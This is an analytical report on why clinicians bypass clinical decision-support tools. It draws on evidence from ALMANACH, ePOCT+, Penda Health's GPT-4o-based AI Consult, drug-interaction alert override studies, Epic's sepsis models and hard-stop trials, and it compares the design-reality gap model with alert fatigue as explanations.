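People who make up a breathing rate probably favour round numbers such as 30 or 40, so an unusual number of these would be a reason to look more closely for false entries. Many even numbers would not by themselves show that entries were false, because a careful nurse may count for half a minute and double the result. The check would be easy to run, since the Burkina Faso project holds records of more than nine million consultations. False entries could also make malaria forecasts less accurate, because researchers have used those records to train forecasting software.

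In a 2026 trial in 32 Rwandan health centres, *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, comparison clinics used the same app as the ePOCT+ clinics but without the algorithm. Comparing the signs recorded in the two groups could help detect whether staff bypass the algorithm. If staff report noticeably different signs when their answers determine the advice, they are either examining children differently or fitting their answers to the treatment they want.

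Mismatched records are harder to interpret. *Digital innovations and health information systems* reports that ALMANACH's figures in the Nigerian state of Adamawa differ from those in routine health reports, and that the difference has grown as more clinics use the tool. False entries, consultations that staff recorded in only one system, and errors in the routine reports could all contribute to the difference.

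An assessor could have foreseen some skipped steps in Tanzania. The project supplied tablets and tests along with training and mentoring, so the gap in technology was small. The nurse in the invented clinic would have had a working oximeter, at least at first. The gap in processes was large, because staff without the tool checked only about a quarter of the signs. By counting how often staff checked each sign before launch, the assessor could have predicted that they would keep skipping the ones they already skipped most. The observers' data could test that prediction, but it would not cover whether staff would leave a step out openly or invent an answer.

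The same reasoning would have failed badly in Somalia. Staff there checked danger signs in only 1.3 per cent of consultations before ALMANACH arrived, so the gap in processes was almost as wide as it could be, yet they checked them in 99 per cent afterwards. The presence of observers probably explains part of the rise. Tan and colleagues suggest that being watched may have inflated results in studies that were shorter and more controlled than theirs. But observers were present in both Somali periods, so they are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

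ALMANACH may also have fitted its setting better than that one gap suggests. *Results from one-year use of an electronic Clinical Decision Support System* explains that the International Committee of the Red Cross decided in 2015 to support ALMANACH's development for places in or emerging from conflict. Staff may have skipped checking for danger signs mainly because nothing reminded them. Asking whether a child can drink or has had convulsions takes only a few seconds, so it is easier to do the check than to fake it.

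## AI Consult in Kenya, a locally fitted tool whose alerts were still ignored

Penda Health, the Nairobi clinic chain that uses AI Consult, also started with fixed rules. In 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees to its record system to remind clinicians how to manage some common conditions. Within a year, according to Korom and colleagues, adherence to guidelines rose from 40 per cent, the national level, to more than 90 per cent. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. They see patients of every age with every kind of complaint. The rules covered only some of these visits, but a language model could comment on any of them.

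Clinicians at Penda often left AI Consult's most serious warnings unresolved, even though the tool had been fitted to their clinics. Penda's staff designed it with the company that supplies their record system, wrote local guidelines into the model's instructions and changed the tool when clinicians complained. This case counts against the idea that a close fit between design and clinic prevents bypass.

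### Advice on request

The first version, launched in February 2024, had no alerts. Clinicians clicked a button to ask for advice and chose what kind they wanted. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) followed its use over eight months and interviewed staff for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. The share of visits in which clinicians used it rose from 4 to 47 per cent. Some clinicians saved it for difficult cases, and a fair number skipped it because they felt sure of their own judgement. Others described slow connections, suggestions of drugs they couldn't get in Kenya, and a local cough syrup that the model mistook for an antibiotic.

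In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had asked for the most detailed kind of advice. They judged that 99 per cent of the model's responses agreed with local guidelines. In 62 per cent of the visits, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice. Many of those visits needed no change, but in 362 the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan after the model had given helpful guidance. These clinicians had asked for the advice, so they were not dismissing an unwanted interruption.

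The reviewers also found 115 responses with potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians adopted 67 (58 per cent) at least partly, whereas they acted on only about 22 per cent of the beneficial advice. A later audit of the most serious cases found that the model had mostly failed to flag a problem, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians can follow such advice without changing their plans, which makes the higher adoption rate less alarming.

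The reviewers and the clinicians disagreed about local fit. The reviewers found only seven responses that didn't suit the patient's circumstances or the clinic's resources, although they noted other local errors. In one, the model treated an oxygen reading of 95 per cent as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Agweyu and colleagues argue that a few poorly fitted answers made users lose trust in the tool, so clinicians ignored good advice too. The interviews partly support this. But clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5 per cent of the answers they rated, so an assessor who relied on those ratings would have found almost no design-reality gap.

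### A check that runs by itself

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. A clinician fills in five parts of the record: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinician finishes typing in one and clicks elsewhere, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

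Only a red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then change the decision or keep it. A change triggers another check, which will probably come back yellow or green if the clinician has dealt with the problem.

Penda had to try several designs to get the timing right. At first it ran the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often told the patient what would happen next, and taking that back was awkward. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert started a check of the half-written notes in the next box, which could set off another red alert, and so on. The engineers removed that trigger. They also added the green tick, because clinicians had been waiting in case a warning was on its way.

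These are improvisations in the gap model's sense, and most of them changed the software to suit the clinic. Few of the systems described so far were adapted this much before launch.

### Left in red

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped to analyse and report it.

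Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert. For comparison, it ran the model silently for the other half of the clinicians and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At the start, both groups left 35 to 40 per cent of visits in red, with the clinicians who were supposed to see the alerts doing barely better.

Clinicians did not strictly ignore all of these alerts. With dozens of clinicians using the tool at once, responses slowed down, and early on the red alerts did not always appear. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were. During those weeks, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's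 breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements.

Penda rewrote the code so that a response took less than three seconds on average. From 1 March it also tried to change how clinicians worked. A respected colleague in each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers urged clinicians who wrote their notes late to write them during the visit, while they could still change the treatment. Penda also showed clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked among their colleagues, which surprised many of them. The left-in-red rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among those without it.

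Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found errors less often when the clinician had it, and the table shows by how much.

| Type of error | Relative reduction in February (95% interval) | Relative reduction from March (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
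| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The February results for diagnosis and treatment are compatible with no effect. The intervals for the two periods overlap, so chance may explain some of the improvement, but the improvement came as clinicians began to resolve more alerts. The choice of tests did not improve, and the alerts about tests seem to have been the least useful. Physicians found testing errors in 29 per cent of visits left red for tests and in 31 per cent of those left green. For treatment, the figures were 68 and 34 per cent.

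Clinicians did not achieve the lower left-in-red rate only by responding to pop-ups. By the end, about 35 of every 100 visits in the group with the tool started with a red alert and 20 finished with one. In the other group, 45 to 50 started red and 40 finished red. So at least half of the 20-visit difference came from clinicians who no longer set off the alert in the first place. (This is approximate, because a visit can turn red later on.)

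Korom and colleagues think clinicians learned from the tool to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the model would not flag. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. When OpenAI's models graded the visits in place of the physicians, the drop in treatment errors looked larger, at 19 to 22 per cent. One possible reason is that clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to a similar model. The physicians also found fewer errors, which suggests that much of the learning was real, but they too judged only what clinicians had written.

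### A trial without added incentives

Because of the coaching and rankings, it is unclear what clinicians do without extra encouragement. A randomised trial that added no incentives or enforcement began in Penda's 16 clinics on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports results for 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research, and two authors hold stock options in Penda.

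The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinician did not (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

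The alerts may still have helped patients despite this result. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure but not a modest benefit, and its estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool weeks earlier and kept what they had learned. Reviewers found that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans and wrote better notes. One Penda clinician told WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that the tool had helped her catch an illness she would otherwise have missed in a child who may need surgery.

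The trial's most useful evidence on bypass comes from 1,000 red alerts. For each alert, a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged whether the advice was safe and appropriate, how far the clinician had followed it, and whether the clinician's response was justified. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of the alerts.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Panel judged it justified | Panel judged it unjustified |
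|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **284** | **716** |

Agweyu and colleagues give the totals in their text and the other numbers in a flow diagram. Only one arrangement of those numbers matches the totals, so the panel must have judged 214 of the 232 refusals (92 per cent) unjustified, and the refused advice safe in 206 of the 232.

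In the Seoul emergency department, by contrast, doctors rejected far more alerts, but most of the alerts were not worth heeding. Among the alerts worth heeding, Seoul's doctors overrode 15 of 28 (54 per cent), while Penda's clinicians refused 206 of 918 (22 per cent). But Penda had many more unjustified refusals per 1,000 alerts, 214 compared with about 39 in Seoul, because almost all of its alerts were worth heeding. More accurate alerts can therefore increase the number of bypasses even as clinicians follow a larger share of the good advice.

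The 716 unjustified responses probably overstate how often clinicians bypassed the alerts, because a red alert often contains several recommendations and a clinician may follow only some of them. In an example that OpenAI published, a patient with tonsillitis also had anaemia that the clinician had not recorded. The model recommended adding the anaemia to the diagnosis and treatment plan, looking for its cause and considering iron tests. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis but did not change the list of tests. A strict reviewer could call that response unjustified, even though the clinician had followed the most important recommendation. The 214 outright refusals are a safer count of bypasses.

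Even that count relies on reading records. A clinician may know that a patient can't pay for a test and not write it down. Physicians can also disagree about the same notes, and in the first study, pairs of physicians reached only fair agreement on whether a visit contained an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29). Still, most of the refusals could be justified only if the panel was wrong about a great many of them.

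Clinicians did show some judgement about which advice to refuse. The panel rated 42 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Judging by the flow diagram, clinicians refused 17 of these (40 per cent), nearly twice the rate for safe advice, and followed the other 25 at least partly.

### Scoring the deployment

Neither Penda nor the researchers scored the design-reality gap, so the scores below are illustrative and based on the published accounts. They use the zero-to-ten scale that Mars used for the teaching service, and describe the second version at its launch and in mid-April, after the fixes and coaching.

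| Dimension | Launch | April | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 5 | 3 | The model expected fuller histories than clinicians wrote, until Penda relaxed the threshold |
| Technology | 6 | 2 | Responses were slow under full load, then took under three seconds |
| Processes | 5 | 3 | Some clinicians wrote notes after the patient had moved on, and coaching reduced this |
| Objectives and values | 2 | 2 | Clinicians liked the help and kept the final say, but some trusted their own judgement more |
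| Staffing and skills | 4 | 2 | Many clinicians did not know what a red alert meant until colleagues explained it |
| Management systems and structures | 1 | 1 | Penda ran the project and already had a quality programme |
| Other resources | 4 | 3 | Visits took longer with the tool |
| **Total** | **27** | **16** | |

The score for time reflects a large difference in the first study, where the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At that rate, a clinician with thirty patients waiting would need more than an hour and a half extra to see them all. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The tool may have become quicker to use, or clinicians may have been spending less time on its advice.

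Both totals fall in the band for projects that might fail partially. The total dropped by 11 points while the left-in-red rate roughly halved, but this supports the model less than it seems to, because anyone scoring the launch today already knows what went wrong. Penda's tests had missed the slow responses, which appeared only when many clinicians used the tool at once. An assessor in January would probably have given technology a 2, for a total of 23.

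Penda's peer rankings are hard to place in the table. They gave clinicians a reason to pay attention, but didn't make the software suit the clinic better or give clinicians a skill they lacked. An assessor could say the rankings narrowed the gap in objectives or in management, but only after seeing that they worked. The April total of 16 also can't be used to predict how many alerts clinicians would refuse, because it is as compatible with 5 per cent as with the 23 per cent that the trial found.

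### Small gaps or too little motivation?

A supporter of the gap model could blame the ignored alerts on the gaps that remained. In the first study's survey, clinicians wanted advice closer to Kenyan guidelines on conditions such as meningitis and heart attack. One complained of a red alert for incomplete treatment after giving a single immediate dose. Another got red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. Clinicians who see a few alerts like these may reasonably start to doubt the rest. The timing also supports the model, since the left-in-red rate fell only after Penda had fixed the delays and the late notes.

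The differences between clinicians are harder to explain with the model. At the tenth percentile, among the clinicians who left the fewest visits in red, the rate fell from about 20 per cent early in the first study to zero by the end. At the ninetieth percentile the rate rose towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally lost interest. All the clinicians worked for the same company and used the same software, and many shared a clinic. A gap score for a clinic would have been the same for every clinician who worked there.

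An assessor could reasonably apply the model to each clinician separately. Someone who writes up notes in batches has a wider gap in processes than a colleague who types while the patient is talking. Penda could test this by using its record system to rank clinicians before launch by how late they write notes, then checking whether the late writers leave more visits in red. If they don't, motivation or confidence would be a better explanation.

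Good fit seems to have been necessary but not enough. An alert that arrives too late can't help, so Penda had to fix the timing. By the time of the trial it had done so, and nearly all the advice was sound, but clinicians still fully followed only a fifth of it. With the first version, they disregarded helpful advice that they had requested. The main weakness in this argument is that Penda's technical fixes and its coaching overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed. An organisation could separate the two effects by fixing the software everywhere and coaching only half of its clinicians.

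### What a looser threshold costs

Penda closed some gaps by changing what clinicians did and others by reducing what the alerts required of them.

| Reason for a red alert | Obstacle at Penda | How Penda responded |
|---|---|---|
| Missing vital signs | None serious, since clinicians needed them for any diagnosis | Kept the alert |
| Unsafe treatment, in notes written late | The patient might already have the medicine | Coached clinicians to write notes sooner |
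| Missing parts of the history | Clinicians would have had to write much fuller notes | Relaxed the threshold |
| No blood pressure for a child | Staff did not routinely measure it | Changed the tool |
| A test the clinic could not do | Clinicians could not comply | Told the model not to ask for it |

Under a gap score, these responses count as equally good because each brings the design and the clinic closer together, but they are not equally good for patients. Coaching kept the safeguard as strict as before. Dropping the request for an unavailable test may do little harm, although a patient who really needs that test should go somewhere that offers it. Relaxing the threshold for histories is riskier. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the missing details were "not unreasonable" to ask for. In the illustrative scores, this change accounts for most of the two-point improvement in information,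 although clinicians' notes did not have to improve.

Many errors already fall below the red threshold. Physicians found a treatment error in 54 per cent of visits left yellow for treatment, and a history error in 23 per cent of those left yellow for history. Clinicians are free to leave the bell unopened when an alert is yellow, so each alert that Penda moves from red to yellow becomes optional too.

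A more lenient threshold triggers fewer alerts, but it can still protect more patients if clinicians take the remaining alerts more seriously. The number of errors prevented depends on both how many errors the tool flags and how often clinicians act on its alerts.

| Threshold | Errors flagged | Share acted on | Errors corrected | Alerts bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 25% | 25 | 75% |
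| Looser | 60 | 50% | 30 | 50% |
| Looser still | 40 | 50% | 20 | 50% |

Both looser settings cut the bypass rate from 75 to 50 per cent, but one corrects more errors than the strict setting and the other corrects fewer. A manager who watched only the bypass rate could not tell which was which. The left-in-red rate has the same flaw, because it falls whenever fewer visits turn red. It did not mislead Penda in the first study, because the silent checks applied the same thresholds to clinicians without the tool, whose rate stayed near 40 per cent. A clinic that gives the tool to everyone has no such comparison group.

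Fitting a tool to local needs can also make it less accurate. Penda wanted answers fast enough to use during a visit, and valued speed more than the better performance of slower reasoning models on difficult cases. That was probably right for a clinician with a patient in the room, and faster models have since made the choice easier. Penda could directly measure the accuracy lost to a looser threshold by running the strict version silently alongside the looser one and asking physicians to review the visits that only the strict version flags.

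## Alert burden as a rival explanation

Nearly all of AI Consult's red alerts were worth heeding. In many hospitals, by contrast, most alerts are false or don't matter for the patient, which suggests a simpler explanation for bypass than the design-reality gap. Clinicians may override alerts because they have learned that the next one probably won't be worth heeding. If so, whether the software came from the same city or another continent should make little difference.

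Overriding an irrelevant warning is not a bypass, but alert fatigue can make a doctor miss a warning that matters.

### Override rates in well-equipped hospitals

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of drug-interaction warnings. It estimates that clinicians override 79.8 per cent of these warnings (95 per cent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7), with rates in individual studies from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. Inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 to more than 90 per cent. The most common reason clinicians gave was some version of "will monitor", which could describe careful practice or a quick way to dismiss the warning.

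Few of these figures seem to come from places like the clinic with the broken oximeter. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, 19 took place in teaching hospitals, academic medical centres or intensive care units. Override rates are also high outside Europe and North America. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report that doctors at a large hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction warnings (92.2 per cent) in 2020.

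Heeks's model measures the distance between a design's assumptions and actual conditions, which can be large even in a rich hospital. The model therefore doesn't quite imply that well-equipped hospitals should have low override rates, as they should if bypass depended mainly on how far the designers were from the users. But where clinicians already override four warnings in five, a worse fit can raise the rate by at most 20 percentage points, which limits how much a gap score could add.

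The override rate also poorly measures how often clinicians ignore warnings they should heed. One study in Poly and colleagues' review covered several types of warning in outpatient care between 2009 and 2011. The last column below shows the study's override rate for each type multiplied by the share of those overrides that reviewers did not find appropriate.

| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | All warnings overridden inappropriately |
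|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Interacting drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings at almost the same rate, but inappropriate overrides were more than ten times as common for kidney warnings. Irrelevant warnings explain the allergy overrides well but can't directly explain the kidney overrides, because reviewers thought most of the overridden kidney warnings deserved a different response. Fatigue from other warnings could explain the kidney overrides, but these doctors overrode fewer than a third of the duplicate-drug warnings, so they were not dismissing every warning.

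Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that fatigue is a more likely cause when override rates are similar for every type of warning. Large differences suggest that doctors misjudge particular risks or that some warnings explain the danger badly. If doctors override interaction warnings because they underestimate the risk, a hospital that assumes fatigue will show those warnings less often, which could hide some dangerous drug combinations.

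Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that said how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate. Like the gap model, this rival explanation is therefore popular but not well tested. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it would distinguish doctors who grow tired of warnings from those who never agreed with them.

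Some evidence suggests that extra alerts reduce attention. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, a 2023 survey paper, cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30 per cent with each additional alert in a visit. At that rate, a doctor who accepted 50 per cent of alerts in visits with one alert would accept about 17 per cent in visits with four. However, Ray and colleagues note that studies have produced conflicting findings on how the number of alerts affects acceptance.

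### Why accurate tools give mostly false alerts

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to look for a serious condition in 10,000 patients, and 1 per cent of them have it. The AI has 80 per cent sensitivity, so it flags 80 of the 100 patients with the condition. It has 90 per cent specificity, so it also flags 990 of the 9,900 patients without the condition. Staff get 1,070 alerts, and about 7 per cent of them are correct.

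The table changes one number at a time.

| Version | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| Sensitivity of 95% | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| Specificity of 99% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 5% of patients have the condition | 400 | 950 | 30% |

Detecting more of the sick patients barely reduces the share of alerts that are false, because healthy patients are so numerous. With the original numbers, staff see about 12 false alerts for every true one. That would happen in Boston or Nairobi, even if the hospital's own nurses had designed the tool.

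The bottom row does depend on location. If a developer tested the tool in a referral hospital where 5 per cent of patients had the condition, 30 per cent of alerts would be true. In a clinic where 1 per cent have it, only 7 per cent would be true, even though the software's sensitivity and specificity were the same. In the gap model, this is a mismatch in information, and an assessor could find it before launch by asking how common the condition is at the clinic.

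An alert system can be useful even if most of its alerts are false. Checking 1,070 alerts at two minutes each takes almost 36 hours, or about 27 minutes for each of the 80 sick patients found. That time is well spent on a condition that kills quickly, provided the hospital has the staff. But a doctor who dismisses every alert unread will be right 93 per cent of the time, and will rarely see the consequences of missing those 80 patients.

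### Sepsis alerts before and after local tuning

Much of the evidence on AI alerts concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record systems, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported.

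The model relied partly on what doctors had already noticed. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, reports that its headline performance fell from 87 per cent to 53 per cent when tested only on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An alert that appears after a doctor has started looking for an infection may be correct, but it doesn't help. Mirugwe adds that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model.

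Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it before switching it on. For a fair comparison, they set the alert threshold at each health system so that the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

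| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged visits that led to sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Risk score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

With the old version, patients developed sepsis in 7 to 14 per cent of flagged visits, so the new version roughly doubled the share of true alerts. But even in Oregon, about three in four flagged patients did not develop sepsis. This is good evidence for the alert-burden account, because most alerts were still false even though tuning a model to a hospital's own patients removes one of the most obvious gaps between design and reality.

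Epic changed the type of model as well as adding local tuning, and nobody tested the new version without tuning, so the benefit of tuning alone is unknown. Wong and colleagues' study shows that alert burden can persist after local tuning, but it can't show whether bypass also persisted, because they did not measure how staff responded to the alerts.

Staff may see even more false alerts for each true one than the figures for whole visits suggest. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested the same version of the model and found that 14.5 per cent of flagged hospital stays involved sepsis, but only about 4 per cent of individual predictions above the threshold were right, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals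 can silence repeat alerts for a few hours. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the rest would still be false.

The differences between the four health systems suggest that local conditions still matter. Michigan had more than twice MetroHealth's rate of sepsis, so a larger share of its alerts should have been true, but the share was smaller. Its patients came from a single referral centre, where many people are very ill for other reasons and sepsis is probably harder to detect. The original model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

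The new version also depends on fast laboratory results. In the first hour of a visit, the model can't give a reliable score without a complete blood count. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30.1 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases because these patients met the criteria within an hour and had no blood count yet, compared with 9.8 per cent at Emory. An assessor could have found this gap by timing a few dozen blood tests. However, the gap leads to missed cases and doesn't explain why doctors dismiss the alerts they get.

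When staff are short, a normally tolerable number of alerts can become too many. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses said they were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) suggests that the model may have become less accurate for these patients. It also points out that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many of the alerts may have been for patients who were becoming dangerously ill.

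### Crude alerts that helped and clever ones that didn't

A large trial in Saudi Arabia suggests that crude alerts can help patients, and therefore that false alerts don't inevitably lead staff to ignore a tool. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024) covers 45 wards in five hospitals. The wards switched on a sepsis alert at different times, in random order, and the software ran silently until then. The alert used no AI and appeared when a patient had at least two of three simple signs.

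NEJM Journal Watch reports that the alert went to both the patient's nurse and doctor, the hospitals expected them to acknowledge it and document what they did, and staff were trained to respond. Significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024). Nobody can say how much of the benefit came from the alert rather than the training, but the result counts against the idea that only very accurate alerts are worth having.

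Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department*, used a similar trial design to test machine-learning alerts in four paediatric emergency departments. The alerts identified children at high predicted risk of shock so that staff could treat more of them before it began. They made almost no difference to the treatment rates, which *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) gives as 39.0 and 38.9 per cent. It also reports no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics. The two trials involved different patients and kinds of ward, so they don't show that simple rules beat machine learning.

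TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins, is the usual example of an AI alert that worked. Nurses and intensive care doctors helped to develop it. In 2022 Adams and colleagues reported that hospital deaths were 18.7 per cent lower in relative terms among patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes this comparison as being at serious risk of bias. Staff may respond faster when patients are more obviously ill or when more nurses are on shift, and both also affect survival.

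Mirugwe contrasts TREWS with Epic's first model and gives much of the credit to the clinicians who helped design TREWS, but acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their training data, in what they predict and in how much support they had from their hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) describes one hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a few fixed criteria. The hospital changed the prediction method and the way staff worked with it at the same time, so the case fits either explanation.

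Other evidence on deaths is encouraging but mixed. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19 per cent lower risk of death with alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) used the records of 718,000 patients in English hospital groups and found that, after adjusting for existing trends, deaths fell significantly in two of the three groups that introduced sepsis screening.

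### Stops that clinicians can't click past

A hospital that worries about clinicians overriding alerts can remove the override button. In a trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested a nearly compulsory stop at two Philadelphia hospitals. It applied to orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen warfarin's effect. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the stop or the usual practice.

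The stop changed prescribing a great deal. After 111 of 194 stops (57.2 per cent), the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 20 of 148 alerts (13.5 per cent) in the other group. But four patients who needed one of the drugs got it late. Penn Medicine reports that the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because of these delays.

The four delays amount to about 2 per cent of the 194 stops. Clinicians held back the drug 111 times, but would have done so only about 26 times at the other group's rate, so the stop prevented roughly 85 risky orders. Whether that justified four delays depends on how many of those patients would have bled, and there were too few alerts to tell. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) still cites the delays as a warning to designers, although it finds that interruptive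 alerts are the only kind supported by randomised trials.

Hospitals can limit the danger by reserving compulsory stops for the most serious errors. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialist hospital with three levels of alert.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
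| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Fewer than 3 per cent of the alerts were mandatory. The comparison exaggerates the effect of making alerts mandatory, because the alert levels also covered different kinds of error. Still, a reminder that changes one prescription in a hundred provides almost no protection, even if it causes little annoyance.

A compulsory stop prevents one form of bypass but not others. If the invented clinic's software blocked every antibiotic until someone entered an oxygen reading, the nurse could still type 98 without measuring. A stop therefore has to be right about the patient, and staff must be able to do what it requires. Accuracy figures can show whether the stop is right, but not whether staff can comply with it.

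### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts predict that clinicians will bypass safety features when alerts are mostly false and the software fits the ward poorly. To test the accounts against each other, researchers need cases with only one of these problems. The London barcode system and the Seoul drug warnings come close.

| Case | Alert burden predicts | Design-reality gap predicts | What happened |
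|---|---|---|---|
| London: useful warnings, but a scanning routine that busy wards struggled to follow | Little bypass | Frequent bypass | Nurses changed course after 93 of 114 wristband warnings, but the busiest ward scanned only 5.6% of medicines |
| Seoul: mostly irrelevant warnings that required no response | Frequent bypass | Little bypass | Doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant warnings |

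Each account fits one of the two cases, probably because the two safety features require different things from staff. A barcode check requires a working scanner, a readable label and a free minute, any of which may be missing when the design fits the workplace poorly. Warning text requires only attention, which irrelevant warnings use up. If this pattern holds, a gap score should better predict when staff bypass required steps, and the share of true alerts should better predict when they bypass warnings. Two cases are far too few to establish the pattern, and AI Consult, which has mostly sound alerts and a close local fit, fits neither account well.

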